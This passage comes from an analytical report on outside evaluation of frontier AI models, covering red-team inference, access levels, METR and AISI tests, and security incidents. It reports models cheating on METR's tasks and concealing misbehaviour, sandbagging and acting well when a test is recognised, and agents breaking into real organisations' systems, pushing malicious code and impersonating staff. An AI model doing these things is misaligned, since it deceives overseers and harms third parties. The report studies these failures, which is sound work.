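| Cost | Fairly low, in the memo's estimate | Lower for Anthropic, which already has the problems and answers |
| Skill in the method | Designing studies of people | Building long tasks for AI agents |
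| Ease of verification | Moderate, since others can inspect or repeat the study | Poor, since outsiders cannot see the tasks |

Many organisations could develop the biology study, so the memo recommends that public bodies fund several third parties to develop it, and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify. Its cost estimate may be too low, since the AI Security Institute considers studies with human participants time-consuming and impractical to run for every area of concern. But the memo assigns tests involving detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons to government, because they could require classified information and extensive access to the model.

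Only Anthropic could have built CoBench without special arrangements. The memo's criterion on sensitive information, which it discusses mainly in terms of government secrets, here favours having the company build the test. But Anthropic is not independent, so the memo's next question is whether a public body would notice if the test did not work. A public body that saw only the final score probably wouldn't, because it could not tell whether the tasks were unreasonably hard, whether the second model graded them correctly, or whether 85% was a sensible threshold.

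The memo mentions that outside developers could get around this by working with a company's data on the company's own servers. For a test like CoBench, they could select some of the problems and check the grading without taking any code off the servers. Third parties can also write general research tasks, as METR did with Sunlight. These are easier to use across companies but less like the daily work of Anthropic's staff, so they can't fully replace a test built from that work.

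### Where the positions conflict

Several of these views are compatible because they concern different jobs. A developer could run tests that third parties had written, and METR could judge the results, without contradicting Barnes, Shlegeris or the Oxford memo. According to the literature that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews, evidence is credible only if external evaluators can scrutinise models independently of their developers. That does not necessarily require outsiders to run everything.

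The developer's skill in elicitation is a reason for it to run the tests, but it also has a reason to stop early. The Forum's advice partly resolves this conflict. The Forum considers replication helpful when a developer reports that a model falls just below a dangerous threshold, and gives autonomous AI research as its example. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's Tier 1 cyber rating for Mythos 5.1, so even by the industry's standards of good practice, that rating seems to need more outside work than the company described.

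Describing the threat is another source of conflict. An outsider who only confirms a developer's work accepts the developer's account of what could go wrong, and may thoroughly check work that addresses the wrong threat. The AI Security Institute lists the freedom to choose which risks to evaluate as a benefit of independence.

The clearest disagreement is over who makes the final decision on deployment. The Frontier Model Forum wants outside findings to inform developers' decisions, whereas Barnes told Filan in 2024 that METR might one day join an official programme with power over deployment.

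## What can an outside red team judge about a model's capability tier?

An external red team can make a much stronger case for moving a model up a tier than for keeping it where it is. For example, Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers mainly because it had not seen the model develop new means of attack. An external red team could have looked for that ability, and one clear success would have undermined Anthropic's reason for the rating. Two weeks without a success would have shown much less, because another team with better tools might still have succeeded.

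### Running the exercise

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI has organised this work since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. OpenAI first decides what it wants to know and whom to ask. Its staff usually choose the first subjects to test, because they know how they developed the model and have seen early test results. Ideally, they pair each subject with a hypothesis about who might harm whom, and how. In the natural sciences, for example, testers might ask whether the model changes how quickly, cheaply or accurately someone could do dangerous work, or how much expertise they would need.

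OpenAI then recruits people to suit the subjects. For GPT-4, it prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias in images. Scientists helped it assess how well the o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments. The outsiders can narrow or widen the list of subjects once they start work.

The company also decides which version of the model the testers will use, which strongly affects what they can find. It then briefs them on the model's known abilities and limits, any safeguards, which risks to focus on and how to record results. Testers can try whatever they like in exploratory work, but in structured work they receive fixed subjects, threat models and a format for their findings.

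A team judging a model's capability tier probably needs a structured briefing, because its members must know which abilities count. Open-ended probing is better for finding dangers that nobody has listed. Testers of GPT-4o, for instance, found that the model sometimes produced speech imitating the user's voice.

Testers may probe a model through an API, which lets them send many prompts automatically, or through the ordinary product, which shows them what users will experience. OpenAI has also built platforms that display several responses side by side. Testers save each prompt with its response, or the whole conversation, and note the subject. They also rate the risk, for example as low, medium or high, and explain how they chose the rating.

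After red teaming, OpenAI works out which findings its existing policies cover and whether it needs new policies. It also turns some findings into automated tests. For example, GPT-4's testers found that the model could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, so OpenAI built tests of whether one model could compress or encrypt a message that another could read.

### From impressions to a tier

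OpenAI's procedure produces records and new tests, but someone still has to decide what they imply about the model's tier. Ahmad and colleagues write that red-teaming needs to be combined with thresholds specified by outsiders and with accountability for the risks testers discover.

The first difficulty is deciding whether a response is any good. As models improve, testers need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is. Most people could not tell a correct yield for a chemical reaction from a plausible guess.

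Testers must also separate the model's contribution from their own. A virologist who spots an error and asks the model to try again is using knowledge that a novice lacks. If the tier concerns help for novices, the virologist may overestimate the model. An expert may also underestimate it by dismissing a flawed answer that a determined novice could repair by trial and error.

Finally, testers have to compare what they saw with the tier's definition. This is fairly easy for Anthropic's lower cyber tier but much harder for the upper biological tier, because no single conversation can show whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist. Testers have to extrapolate from small pieces of work to a long project.

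A team can make its judgement more reliable by writing down beforehand what would count as evidence for the tier. Its members can also record their own probabilities before they discuss the model, so that one confident expert doesn't sway the rest. The judgement still involves guesswork, but these records make it easier for others to see how the team reached it.

### Why failure proves less than success

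*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. When a model completes a task, evaluators know it can do at least that much, though they may be unsure how well the ability carries over to conditions outside the test. When the model fails, they have no principled way to tell whether they elicited its best performance.

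One example is a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, where the original results reflected the testers' harness as much as the model. In those tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of a common type. When a project called Naptime gave the same model a different harness, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

A model that fails every attempt in a test may still succeed some of the time. Suppose a red team makes 30 independent attempts at a dangerous task and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore roughly 10%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

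A success rate below 10% can still be dangerous. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of failing 30 times in a row. Someone who made 100 attempts with that model would almost certainly succeed at least once. The red team would need about 300 attempts without a success to bring the upper bound on the success rate down to 1%.

The bound also applies only to the method the team used. If all 30 attempts relied on a poor harness, they provide almost no evidence about what the model could do with a better one. If one expert keeps rephrasing the same idea, the attempts are not independent, and the true bound is looser than 10%.

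A second calculation, with illustrative inputs, shows how a red team's verdict should change someone's opinion of a model's tier. Suppose that before the exercise, there is a 30% chance that the model belongs in the higher tier. The team has a 60% chance of recognizing a higher-tier model and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a lower-tier one. The table shows the average results for 1,000 such models.

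| | Team raises an alarm | Team stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is in the higher tier | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Model is below it | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Of the 250 models that set off an alarm, 180 are in the higher tier, so an alarm raises the probability that a model is in that tier from 30% to 72%. Of the 750 that don't, 120 are in the higher tier, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability to 16%. That is an improvement, but a 16% chance of having too few safeguards may still be unacceptable when the possible harm is catastrophic.

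The result depends heavily on how often the team would recognise a higher-tier model. If it would do so 90% of the time, its silence would lower the probability to about 5%, compared with 25% if it would do so only 30% of the time. A second, equally good team that also stayed silent would cut the 16% to about 8%, provided the two teams' mistakes were independent. They might not be, since two groups of biologists who use the same harness may well miss the same thing.

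A red-team exercise does not show how often its testers would detect a higher-tier model. A developer could estimate this detection rate by giving testers several unlabelled models, including some that other evidence already places in the higher tier. Without a similar test, people who rely on a red team's failure to find higher-tier capabilities are guessing at the detection rate, which is the most important number for interpreting that result.

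When a red team finds no dangerous capability, how reassuring that is also depends on who might misuse the model. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can, but perhaps not more than a well-funded state. Evaluators can gain an advantage by using a model without safety training or by training it for the dangerous task, but they lose that advantage if attackers steal the model's weights.

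Testers can learn more from how a model fails than from the number of failures. The red-teamers who saw Mythos 5.1 present guesses as if they were real doses and yields learned why a novice might go wrong. But this evidence is limited because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, a model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task might get what it lacks from material in a user's prompt.

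### When the tests run out

Evaluators could rely less on impressions if they had tests hard enough to show the limits of a model's abilities. METR's time horizon used to be such a test for software work.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's 50% time horizon. METR hires skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long the task takes humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

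This horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster. A model does not have an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who already knows the code.

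When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours), according to The Decoder. METR said this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

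The interval is so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. It had enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to half. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Even a more precise estimate of a model's time horizon on software tasks would not establish its capability tier in another field. In notes on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. A model's software horizon is therefore weak evidence of its skill in a biology laboratory.

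When METR tested Mythos 5 in June, it had to rely partly on watching how the model worked. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and added that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

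METR has since added harder tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes some that would take people far longer than the original ones and others with no single right answer. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the designs useful.

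The open-ended tasks extend what METR can measure, but people have to grade some of the results, so harder tests don't necessarily remove the need for judgement. People who know a job well can also see weaknesses that a benchmark score doesn't show. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) took the open-ended approach further by trying six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities.

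### How reliable are impressions?

The best-known evidence that impressions can mislead comes from a randomised trial of programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task.

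Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They could not rule out that the experiment itself had some effect, but the slowdown persisted across their analyses. They also warned against concluding that AI was useless in other settings or that later models would not help.

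In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some people refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers worked on other things while an AI agent was running, which made their time hard to measure.

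So the 19% slowdown is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but it is still good evidence that experienced people can misjudge how much a tool helps them, and even whether it helps at all. Self-reports remain common. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR gave reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Anthropic's survey of its own staff also relied on self-reports.

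These results apply only partly to red teams. The developers were estimating how long work would have taken under conditions they had not experienced, whereas a red-teamer can often check directly whether an answer is correct. The developers also erred by overestimating AI. A red team that did the same would put a model in too high a tier, which costs the lab money but is safer for everyone else. Experts in other fields might not err in the same direction.

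### Measuring the help directly

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

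Nobody had to work without AI, so this design gives people less reason to drop out. Participants also could not choose tasks that suited the tools. But the pilot covered only one task, which had a clear measure of success. Because it compared two models with each other, it cannot show how much either model helps compared with having no AI.

The same method could test whether a model helps novices in biology. Researchers would randomly give some novices a model and leave others with ordinary internet search. Everyone would attempt the same harmless laboratory procedure, chosen because it requires some of the skills needed for dangerous work. Graders would not know who had used the model. Similar studies of whether AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats had produced mixed results when Becker and colleagues wrote in 2025.

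Such a trial measures what untrained people manage to do, which a virologist talking to a model can only guess. But it can miss a real effect. Suppose 10% of novices complete the procedure without the model and 20% with it. A trial with 50 people in each group would usually fail to find a statistically significant difference. It would need about 200 in each group for an 80% chance of finding one. A small trial that finds no significant effect therefore doesn't show that the model is no help, just as a red team's failure to find a capability doesn't show that the model lacks it.

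A novice trial gives direct evidence about whether a model helps people with little training, but much less evidence about Anthropic's upper biological tier, which concerns specialists. Laboratory trials also take time, so the developer may have released a stronger model before the researchers finish. Expert impressions are faster to collect, so a developer could use them to make a provisional decision and then use a trial to check how accurate the experts were.

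### What a quick check can catch

Even a short, subjective check can expose a large understatement of a model's capability. Suppose a developer had reported GPT-4 Turbo's 5% score on CyberSecEval 2, and an outsider had then tried the better harness. If each attempt had a 71% chance of success, the outsider would have had about a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts. Once the harness existed, casting doubt on the developer's number would have taken only an hour or two of work.

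Small errors are much harder to catch. Showing that the true rate was 10% rather than 5% would have taken well over a hundred attempts. A brief red-teaming exercise is therefore a reasonable way to check a claim that a model is far below a threshold, but a poor way to determine whether it is just below one.

Impressions also have an advantage over a fixed test, because an expert can change course after seeing something odd. OpenAI's testers discovered voice imitation without a benchmark for it. Ahmad and colleagues consider external testing especially valuable when a system is so new that nobody yet knows what a good benchmark would measure.

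They also describe red-teaming as taking a lot of time and money, though it takes less than building a large set of tests or running a trial. They recommend turning the findings into automated tests to get more use out of them. Findings also go out of date as developers update their models, so a correct judgment that one version is below a threshold may not hold for the next.

### Hidden intentions

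A scheming model, one that covertly pursues its own aims, might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which would make its capability tier seem lower than it is. Evaluators call this sandbagging. To rule it out, they would need to know something about the model's motives as well as its skills.

Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* examines whether testers could tell from behaviour alone that a model is scheming. Before a model's release, testers would search for situations in which it does something very bad, then study the worst cases. This might produce strong evidence of scheming. For example, if a model took an apparent chance to escape through a series of carefully chosen, dishonest actions, its behaviour would be hard to explain innocently.

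Good behaviour is much weaker evidence. A scheming model could behave well whenever it suspected a test, and in METR's experience models usually recognise tests. It could also misbehave so rarely that testers would be unlikely to see it. Redwood Research suggests that testers might be able to do 0.1% as many runs as the model will have in use. If a model misbehaved once in a million runs, testers who tried 100,000 situations would have about a 10% chance of seeing it, while 100 million uses would produce around 100 incidents.

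The essay also estimates that a developer who wants to lower its suspicion that its model is scheming from 20% to about 1% needs evidence roughly 20 times as likely to come from an innocent model as from a scheming one. It suggests that this kind of testing might provide a factor of 2 but would struggle to reach 10. In the illustrative red-team calculation above, silence had a factor of 2.25.

Searching harder for bad behavior may not help much, because with enough effort, automated methods can probably find inputs that make almost any model behave badly, whether or not it is scheming. Similarly, if a model writes code with an obvious security flaw, testers may not be able to tell whether it was sabotage or an ordinary mistake.

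Because the evidence is so ambiguous, a developer would struggle to commit in advance to a rule for interpreting it. Redwood Research worries that the developer could then report whatever conclusion it preferred without clearly breaking its own policy. Outsiders would have trouble challenging that conclusion because it would depend on many small choices by the researchers. Judgements about capability tiers have some of this problem too, but checking whether a model completed a task is usually easier than checking why it behaved as it did.

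The essay still recommends some behavioural testing, partly because the first scheming models may be careless enough to get caught. But it recommends that a responsible developer short of time put three times as much effort into other control techniques, which aim to limit the harm a model can do even if it is scheming.

As a partial remedy for sandbagging, evaluators can train a model on examples of the task it may be failing on purpose, which might force it to show its real ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work where people can supply the examples, as with known software flaws. It would not work for the undiscovered attack methods that matter for Anthropic's upper cyber tier, because there would be no examples to train on.

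## How do access and time change what outside testers find?

How often a red team would recognise a higher-tier model depends partly on the team's skill and partly on its access level: how much of the model it can use, how much the developer tells it, and how long it has. The developer usually controls all three. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats them as separate dimensions and combines them into three levels, AL1 to AL3.

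An outside evaluator can have black-box, grey-box or white-box access to a model. With black-box access, the evaluator can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and allows fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can also study and alter the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a prompt.

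A developer can give outside testers information about the model's training data, deployment and safeguards, and about its own test results, each in more or less detail. For test results, it might offer only an assurance, as OpenAI once did when it told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's. It might also describe its methods and sample sizes, or share full reports and transcripts.

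The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, half the code's figure.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and outputs, chain of thought, earlier versions, a version without safety training, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, filter responses | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, full access to filters |
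| Information | System prompt and tools, topics in the training data, assertions about internal tests, details of safeguards | Deployment settings, detailed test methods | Breakdown of the training data, design of the agent software, full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No more than AL1 | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

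Charnock and colleagues' description of AL1 is not quite consistent. They write that evaluators at this level have too little time to design their own tests or rerun failed ones, but they also set a minimum of 20 business days, which they treat elsewhere as enough time to do both.

### Which mistakes each level prevents

AL1 prevents testers from mistaking a refusal for an inability. Safety training makes a model decline dangerous requests, and separate filters may block its answer even when it complies. A tester who counts every failure as an inability will include these refusals and blocked answers. Testing a version without safety training, with the filters off, removes most of the problem.

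The chain of thought, which AL1 also includes, helps testers tell whether a model failed because it couldn't do the task or because it didn't try hard. It can also reveal problems that don't show up in the score. For example, Apollo found in GPT-5.5's chain of thought that the model often suspected it was being tested for alignment.

AL1 only partly solves the problem of testing the wrong version. It gives evaluators versions from several points in training, so they can see how an ability developed, but the developer may keep changing the model after testing starts, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. A longer testing period can make this worse, because a team that needs 20 days before the release has to start with a less finished model. A developer could reduce this problem by giving evaluators a long period with an early version, then a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final one.

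Weak elicitation is harder to fix, but AL2 helps. Evaluators can fine-tune the model on examples of a task, which may bring out an ability that prompts alone did not. They can also learn how the developer ran its own tests and copy what worked. Word probabilities make each test more informative. Suppose a model would answer a multiple-choice question correctly 30% of the time. Asking it 100 times gives an estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, whereas an evaluator who can see the probabilities can read off the 30% from a single query. This advantage shrinks if the model reasons at length before answering, because the probabilities then depend on which line of reasoning it followed.

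Charnock and colleagues include the design of the agent software that a developer builds around its model only at AL3, because it could reveal valuable intellectual property. This seems late, given how much difference better agent software made to GPT-4 Turbo's score on CyberSecEval 2. The levels therefore follow the sensitivity of each kind of access more closely than its usefulness, and an evaluator who can make only a few requests might sensibly ask for good agent software before word probabilities.

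AL3 could also expose contaminated tests, where the model saw the questions during training and its score partly measures memory. Evaluators could run controlled searches of the training data at this level, the fullest disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe. At AL1 they learn only which sensitive topics the data covered, which is too general to show whether it included particular questions. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 covers, so contamination is probably the error that outsiders are least able to check at present.

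A model's activations may show that it is deliberately underperforming even when its written reasoning does not. Researchers have had some success using activations this way on models whose weights are public.

### The case against black-box testing

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, and several colleagues had already made the case for deeper access before these levels existed, arguing in 2024 that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, summarise the argument that evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on which ones they choose. Black-box methods had also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers.

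Developers reasonably objected that someone who can see enough of a model's internals may be able to work out its design or even recover some of its weights. Casper and colleagues proposed that evaluators either use special interfaces that keep the model on the developer's servers or work on the developer's premises.

Outside testers' black-box access has since expanded considerably. Some can now read the chain of thought and use versions with fewer safeguards. Government testers have sometimes received more. Anthropic gave American and British government teams details of its safeguards' design, lists of known weaknesses and the scores its filters assigned to each prompt. But according to Charnock and colleagues, as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had publicly tried white-box methods on a leading developer's closed model. They considered AL2 clearly feasible and thought existing legal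 and technical protections could handle the remaining security risks.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on June 26, 2026, fairly generous access still produced an unclear measurement. METR (2026) could use the final version of the model through an API, read its raw chain of thought, and test a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. This was roughly AL1 access to the model, with some help on elicitation. METR does not mention access to fine-tuning, word probabilities or activations, or say how long it had for testing.

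METR tried to measure Sol's 50% time horizon on its software tasks, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. It exploited flaws in the test environment or used methods that the task had ruled out. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
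| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three use the same runs. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures probably understates the model's ability, since some might have succeeded honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement, and it thought the wording of prompts and tasks could also affect how often a model cheats.

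More access to the model would not necessarily have helped, because METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on. Repairing old tasks and running them again takes time. METR was also fortunate to have transcripts to check. An evaluator with only a list of passes and failures might have reported a horizon of 270 hours.

METR therefore relied on other evidence, mainly benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This does not confirm OpenAI's own determination that Sol did not reach even the lower High threshold, because a model could pass High and still be well short of Critical.

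Sol's faults, which included concealing misbehaviour, were fairly obvious, and OpenAI had caught some of them by monitoring its own staff's use of the model. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would probably notice something worse. But if a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. METR thought ordinary pre-release testing could not settle this question, because doing so would take deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

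### Models that recognise a test

A test helps predict what a model will do elsewhere only if the model acts much the same when nobody is testing it. METR saw substantial signs that Sol was reasoning about its test environment.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 43% of the tests, as Mythos 5.2 seemed to do in Anthropic's behaviour audit, it misbehaves in about 3.5% of those it doesn't recognise. If it recognises 95%, that rate rises to 40%. The same 2% score could therefore come from a fairly safe model or a dangerous one. This calculation assumes that the recognised tests were otherwise as likely to prompt misbehaviour as the rest, which may not be true, since the least realistic tests are the easiest to recognise.

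When a model suspects it is being tested, evaluators cannot easily correct for the effect because they seldom know how it would have behaved otherwise. AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage AI safety research, and neither did so spontaneously. AISI found this encouraging but could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation.

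Access to a model's chain of thought helps evaluators, though the model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Evaluators can also make tests more realistic, for example by giving the model real tools and an internet connection. In 2026, several organisations found that doing this could be risky.

### Attacks on the evaluator

Anyone who wants to use an unreleased model, or one without safeguards, can try to steal access from the developer or from one of its evaluators, which may have far fewer security staff. METR (2026) described two security incidents involving outside attackers. It found no sign that the attackers had obtained sensitive information, but considered both incidents near misses.

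In March, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server that turned out to be open to the public. Someone stole a key to METR's account for a developer's public models and used it for three weeks, spending about $600,000 in credits. METR restricts access to unreleased models and confidential information, and this researcher had none, which limited the damage.

METR was slow to notice the theft partly because heavy use and strange error messages are normal for an evaluator. The developer had also provided the credits for free, which spares an evaluator from depending on a developer's fees but meant that no bill drew attention to the theft. METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key either.

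In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to the most advanced models probed METR's public systems and tried to deceive its staff. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left a database containing some unpublished evaluation data reachable from outside. Some of the data came from sensitive models and should not have been stored there. An independent security researcher found the fault and reported it. The attackers had come across the same system, but METR saw no evidence that they had learned how to access the data.

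METR temporarily shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data. It later hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones and began monitoring its keys for unusual use. These are sensible precautions, but they take money and staff that a small evaluator could otherwise have used for testing. Developers' employees also have to spend time setting up and supervising outside evaluators' access.

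### A test environment left online

The models themselves caused more serious trouble. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. After OpenAI reported that its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment, Anthropic checked 141,006 runs for unauthorised access and found it in six.

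Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environment. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither had checked every connection before the tests began or watched the runs closely enough to notice the mistake. The earliest of the six runs dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

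Both companies could have prevented the incidents, but Anthropic decided to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That seems right, because it supplied the models and had turned off the safeguards that come with its released products. However, this decision does not settle who should check the connection next time, and when two organisations work together, each can easily assume that the other has done it.

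Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began its review. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. The company acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. An earlier company-wide effort to improve security had overlooked evaluations, especially those run with outside partners.

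By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed outside cyber tests under new conditions. These apply to every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the environment must have no internet connection except to the model itself, and testers must verify this before each evaluation. They should first ask the model, under close supervision, to look for ways out of the environment. They must also confirm that the task is solvable, state clearly which systems are off limits, and monitor each run so that they can stop it. Anthropic now asks partners to phrase limits as instructions, because telling the model that it has no internet access can mislead it if that is false.

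Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they believed their targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of that explanation. Its researchers had concluded that the models tended to misread evidence that the targets were real, and were sometimes willing to cause harm to complete the task. They had also found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first review had missed. Staff discovered the gap while assembling material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. Anthropic still thought that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

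### AISI's test of Mythos 5

In the British case, AISI intentionally gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a single hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

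Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%. Sol did so in one of its 35 runs. These rates come from an unusual task with open internet access, so they are weak evidence of how often the models would do this in ordinary use.

AISI was responsible for containment because the tests took place in its research environment. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed for this evaluation. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules.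 This was only part of the cause, because the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed.

AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and worked on security with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests.

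These pauses may help explain why Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, reports no outside test of cyber capability. Anthropic had only recently allowed such tests to resume, and the government institute that tested Opus 5 in July was still rebuilding its testing environment. A single failure at an evaluator can therefore leave a gap in the evidence about the next model, particularly when so few organisations can run these tests.

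The new precautions did not prevent every further incident. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports three incidents in October, during an outside alignment evaluation involving Trajectory Labs, in which agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. The agents did not reach any private data.

The incidents also expose a weakness in the AL1 to AL3 scale. Charnock and colleagues worried mainly about leaked secrets and evaluators misusing a model, and they associated greater danger with access to its internals. But besides the internet connection, the main factor in these incidents was a model with its filters off, which belongs to AL1. An evaluator who studies activations on a developer's server may pose less risk to the public than one who runs an unfiltered agent with black-box access. The security evaluators need depends on what the model can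 do during the test as well as how much of it they can see.

### The price of a safe simulation

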